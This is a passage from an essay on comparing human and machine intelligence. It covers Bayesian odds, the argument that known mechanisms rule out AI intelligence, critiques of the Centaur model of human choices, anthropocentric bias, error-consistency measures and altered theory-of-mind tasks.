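How the two inferences combine is easiest to see in terms of odds:

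odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(behaviour | ability) / *P*(behaviour | no ability).

Suppose that, before the neighbour speaks, shared biology puts the odds that she can reason about everyday causes at 100 to 1 in favour. For an unfamiliar machine, the odds might be 1 to 10. Suppose also that something with this ability is five times as likely to give a good diagnosis of the boiler as something without it. A good diagnosis then raises the neighbour's odds to 500 to 1 and the machine's to 1 to 2. After three more independent successes, each equally strong evidence, the machine's odds are about 62 to 1.

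These invented numbers illustrate that a fair comparison applies the same rule to the person and the machine, even though we may need more evidence from the machine to reach the same conclusion. The factor of five may also favor the machine too much if it has read thousands of boiler manuals.

### One black box or two

The best-known attack on parity is the letter to *Nature* in which Vannacci replied to Chen and colleagues in April 2026. Its argument has five steps:

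1. The concept of intelligence comes from the human case, a natural phenomenon whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.
2. When we attribute intelligence to people, there is no other explanation of their cognitive behaviour, and we don't need one.
3. People designed and built language models, and they know the principle on which the models work, which is statistical optimisation of next-token prediction.
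4. This principle is enough to explain what the models do, without any appeal to understanding or intelligence.
5. Evidence of artificial general intelligence would therefore have to be behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

The letter grants that it is hard to retrace the steps behind a particular output. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's longer version in Italian, adds that complexity is different from opacity in principle, and that our ignorance about human thought does not justify concluding that we don't understand systems we built ourselves. That is right, but how much anyone understands about a language model has to be settled by examining language models.

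"Statistical optimisation" describes how training set a model's weights, but it doesn't sufficiently explain the model's answers because it doesn't specify the procedure the model follows to produce them. Keller and Eisenmann say the first of two common misconceptions about language models is that a simple training objective implies simple internal processing. They compare training with evolution, in which the simple goals of surviving and reproducing have produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. Knowing that natural selection favours wolves that reproduce doesn't explain how a pack brings down an elk.

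A sufficient explanation of a model's success should not apply equally to a model that fails. GPT-2 and today's models began with the same kind of training, yet only today's models give sensible advice about bears. Something besides the training goal must explain the difference, such as the amount of data, the later training or the procedures the newer models have learned.

Developers don't necessarily understand the systems they design, since they leave the weights to training. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's view that opacity is relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the facts she would need to explain it. In a bank that uses software to assess loans, for example, a teller needs to know what to type in and what the risk score means, while an engineer needs to know about the variables between the input and the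 score.

People can explain why a language model writes one token at a time, but not why it spotted the flaw in a contract. They can also explain some things about the human brain. Calling either a black box is therefore incomplete without saying what about it remains unexplained.

The last step of the argument rules out too much. Every machine's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so a machine could pass Vannacci's test only until someone understood it well enough. If neuroscientists one day explained exactly how the neighbour's neurons led her to the faulty thermostat, then by the same rule we should stop calling her intelligent.

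Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from people, so they remain intelligent whatever scientists discover about them, just as water was still water after chemists found out what it consists of. This is reasonable, but it abandons the idea that a known mechanism rules out intelligence, so what matters is the kind of mechanism. ELIZA's keyword rules do explain away its apparent understanding, because they ignore most of what the user typed. An internal step from Dallas to Texas, and from there to Austin, looks more like an explanation of how the model reasons than evidence that it doesn't reason.

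Human behaviour can also have rival explanations. A teacher who receives a perfect proof from a weak student wonders whether the student memorised it, and sets a different problem to find out.

The Italian essay contains a better argument. It describes the mechanism as producing coherent sequences through optimisation over an enormous body of text. Training fitted the model to what intelligent people have written, which would explain why its output resembles their writing even if it had no intelligence. This is close to the mimicry argument, and it doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the network. A teacher would reason the same way after learning that a student had a copy of the model answers. The student may still be able to do the work, but an essay that resembles those answers is no longer much evidence that they can.

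Like the mimicry argument, Vannacci's case gives strong reason to discount a thoughtful tone as evidence, but only weak reason to discount success on new problems, such as ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games. It supports discounting successes that imitation could have produced, but gives no reason to discount the others.

### What each side would need to know

Opacity makes the claims of both critics and enthusiasts hard to support. A critic may say that people grasp the concept of a queue, while a model only tracks patterns that go with queues. The critic then has to explain what people do beyond tracking a sufficiently rich pattern, and nobody can yet do that. An enthusiast who says that the model grasps the concept just as we do needs the same explanation.

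Two kinds of claim avoid the problem. One is about ability, such as the claim that a model can recognise new kinds of queue as reliably as most adults. Chen and colleagues mostly make claims of this kind, since they deny that intelligence has to work as it does in people. The other is that a person and a model use different procedures. If they have the same information and the same chance to use it but consistently respond differently, their procedures differ somewhere, even if we know neither procedure.

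It is much harder to show that two processes are the same, because different processes can produce similar outputs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes this point against Centaur, a language model that researchers trained to behave like participants in psychological experiments.

### A model of 60,000 participants

In *Centaur* (preprint 2024, revised version in *Nature* 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta. They collected the results of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session in ordinary English. A transcript might include a description of a small white triangle, the key the person pressed, and the correct key. They then trained the model to predict the key presses by adjusting a set of added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the model's size.

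The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The average penalty, calculated as in ordinary language-model training, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training, and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for the particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

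Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some games that differed from those in its training. It was trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure and tested on a version about magic carpets. It was also tested on a gambling game with three options, although the closest games in its training had two. Its internal states predicted participants' brain activity better than Llama's did. This is weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it seems, because a network with so many internal states can match a brain scan in many ways.

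Centaur matches human choices, but that is not enough to identify how people choose. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Their main complaint is that it offers no mechanism. A theory such as ACT-R, which describes the mind as a set of interacting memory and action systems, rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern, or almost any other regular pattern, given the data.

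The criticism applies more to the method than to the trained model. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on an experiment about economic games, and it predicted human responses with 64 per cent accuracy but those of artificial agents with only 35 per cent. The trained model is evidently specific to people. That may be because of the data it was trained on, however, and a good fit to the data doesn't explain why people produced them.

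A model can match people on short-term memory tests of the usual length but differ from them on longer ones. People can usually repeat about seven digits. On digit lists of the length used in its evaluation, Centaur predicted people's responses better than specialised models did, as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues note in a criticism summarised in University of Edinburgh lecture slides. But Bowers and colleagues also found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People forget because their short-term memory is small. Centaur has the whole list in its context, so it must have learned to imitate forgetting over the usual range without having the limit that causes it.

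### Predicting choices and making them

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from behaving like a person. Its example is a gambling game with 100 rounds and two slot machines. The first machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, but after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. If a player stays with the first machine until round 55 and then switches for good, a program that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the same program played the game itself, it would never switch, and would spend half the game at the wrong machine.

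Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by feeding its own choices back to it. Centaur predicted choices better than ordinary Llama did, but it adapted to the swap less clearly, and in some runs it never adapted. Those choices came from a simple mathematical model of learning, not from people, which makes the comparison with humans less direct. In another game, for which they had human data, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they find out. Centaur did not show this effect.

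Binz and colleagues had reported the opposite, that Centaur's exploration was human-like when it played the same game by itself. The two groups used different measures, which may partly explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, Centaur's ability to predict participants' choices is much better established than its ability to stand in for a participant.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised the more basic suspicion that a model might ignore the task and predict the next key press from the earlier ones, because people often repeat or alternate their choices. On some experiments, Centaur kept much of its accuracy when the text contained only the record of earlier choices.

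Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this suspicion more widely. They trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from the descriptions of 27 experiments. They measured the share of the models' predictive success that remained with the score

*R* = (ln *k* − penalty after removal) / (ln *k* − original penalty),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the penalty for guessing evenly among them. With two options, guessing costs 0.693. If a model's penalty is 0.493 with the full text and 0.525 without the instructions, *R* is 0.168/0.2, or 0.84.

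That was in fact the average result when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", *R* fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the record of choices, it was −0.26. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments in most cases. But scores below zero suggest that the stripped texts also confused the models, so the drop may exaggerate how much they normally rely on the missing details.

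The smaller models also responded sensibly to changes in order. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling the earlier sets hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money now or later depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change them. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without such training.

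Oh and Gobet conclude that the shortcut charge fails in its simple form, but that the models are still not a theory of cognition. They recommend using the models to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is. If a psychologist's theory predicts behaviour much less accurately than a trained network does, the theory has missed some regularity, and the psychologist knows where to look for it.

*Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) gives another reason why the match is uninformative about mechanism. A participant plays the slot machines, while Centaur reads a story about someone playing them and predicts how it continues. Both end in a key press, just as a chess player and a commentator may name the same next move. The commentator may well have to think about chess to predict the move, but playing and predicting are different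 tasks, and what helps with one won't always help with the other.

### Unequal standards

Cameron Buckner has applied the idea of anthropofabulation, the bias of comparing machines with an idealised person, to neural networks. A child who plays with a toy duck for an hour sees it from a great many angles, and each view could count as a training example. Critics may therefore understate the child's data when they contrast the few examples a child needs with the millions of pictures a network needs. It also idealises people to assume that they can say why they made a choice, since people in choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made.

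Buckner's point implies that researchers should measure people as well as machines. The results can favor either one, and children still learn language from far fewer words than models do.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two forms of anthropocentric bias in 2024. The first, which Firestone also warns against, is to take a failure as proof that a system lacks a competence, without considering what else might have caused the failure. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy had found an example in 2023. A tester can ask a model whether "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical, or check whether the model gives "is" a lower probability than "are" in that position. The direct question tends to make models look worse, because it also tests whether they can answer questions about grammar. The second form is to dismiss a successful strategy because people would have used a different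 one, as someone might dismiss Claude's two-route addition.

Both warnings are fair, but defenders of machines can abuse them, because they can always think of an obstacle that might have caused a failure. A tester can guard against this by deciding in advance which obstacles would excuse a failure, then removing them to see whether performance improves. Testers should likewise accept an unfamiliar strategy only if it works on new cases, as with the unintended rules for grid puzzles.

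John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues argued in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human officials. A judge who refuses bail has to give reasons, such as a risk that the accused will flee, but doesn't have to explain how their neurons produced the decision. The researchers thought that practical reasons like these should usually be enough from a machine too. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a stricter standard for algorithms in 2022.

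In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a point about science similar to that of Zerilli and colleagues. Some uncertainty is unavoidable even in research done entirely by people, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's results may be unusually demanding.

There can be good reasons to treat a human judge and a program differently. A biased judge affects one courtroom, while a biased program may decide every case in a country, and an appeal court can compare a judge's written reasons with those of other judges. These are reasons about trust and responsibility, so someone can demand transparency before relying on a machine and still think it intelligent. A court could accept that a system predicts very well but refuse to use it because nobody can audit it, just as it would refuse to appoint a brilliant judge who never gave reasons.

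One way to check for a double standard is to ask whether we would demand the same of a person in the same position. Testing a model on new problems because it may have seen the old ones passes this check, since teachers do the same with students, but refusing to count any success because the model is software fails it.

### Patterns of error

Mistakes can distinguish procedures that give the same right answers. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in 2020. Suppose a person and a network each label 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right about 64 pictures and both wrong about 4, so they would agree in being right or wrong on 68 per cent of the pictures. The measure compares the observed agreement with this expected agreement:

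*κ* = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If they actually agree on 84 per cent, *κ* is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance. Geirhos and colleagues found that people tended to fail on the same pictures as each other, and so did image-recognition networks, but the overlap between people and networks was only slightly above chance. So the networks were doing something different from people even where their scores were similar. Those networks are now old, and the result is not evidence about language models.

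The kind of mistake can be informative too. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number, and have to work out from feedback which rule applies. The rule then changes without warning. A person may stick to the old rule for too long or abandon the right one by accident. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur, which had not trained on this test, sort the cards itself, it made substantially more of both mistakes than people did.

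Mistakes that people and a model share are harder to interpret, because the model may have learned them from human text. They are better evidence that both use a similar procedure when people rarely write those mistakes down.

### Altered tasks

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argue that models should be judged on whether they explain what happens when an experimenter changes one feature of a task, rather than on how well they predict overall. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) connects this proposal with a philosophy of science in which a claim gains support by passing a test it would probably have failed if it were false. Predicting the usual choices in a familiar experiment is rarely such a test, because many mechanisms would pass.

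Research on theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe and want, shows what altered tasks can reveal. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a child with a theory of mind knows that the person will expect chocolate. Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, so that models could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do.

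Tomer Ullman changed the story in 2023 by making the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would expect chocolate. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no theory of mind. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues later found that many such mistakes happened because the model failed to infer that a person can see inside a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this explicitly, the model got many of the altered stories right.

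The first alteration exposed a failure, and the second helped to identify its source. GPT-3.5 had trouble working out what a person could see, but given that information, it could often work out what she would believe. People make this mistake much less often, presumably because they have a lot of experience with seeing through glass. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the same method can be used to test any model, as well as children.

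Keller and Eisenmann use this research to illustrate the second of the two misconceptions they describe, that a cognitive ability is either present at a human level or completely absent. Abilities vary in degree among people too. Someone can be good at judging what a friend believes and poor at judging what a stranger from another culture believes. A single systematic failure therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, so a comparison should report which changes a system can handle, alongside the results of people who faced the same changes.

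### Effects of intervention

An experimenter can also give a person and a model the same help and compare the effects. For example, many more people solved the tumour problem after a hint that the story about the general might help. A model could be given the same hint, with unfamiliar stories so that it couldn't remember the answer. If it had already noticed the analogy without the hint, it would be better than people at noticing. If it still failed after the hint, its difficulty would lie in applying the analogy. Neither conclusion would require a theory of how analogies work.

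Interventions inside the brain are harder to match with interventions inside an AI system, although Vilas and colleagues observe that neuroscience and interpretability research have much the same goals and methods. Researchers can compare which abilities survive the loss of particular parts of a brain or an AI system, even without explaining what each part does.

The men who had lost most of their grammar could still do structured arithmetic, while blocking the J-space had something like the reverse effect on Claude. So in both, fluent language and some kinds of reasoning depend partly on different resources. The parallel is loose, because removing a brain region is very different from removing a set of states in a network, and the tests also differed. A closer comparison would give people and models the same tasks and predict beforehand which tasks each loss should affect. Researchers mostly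 have to rely on accidental injuries to study this in people, but they can switch any part of a model off and back on.
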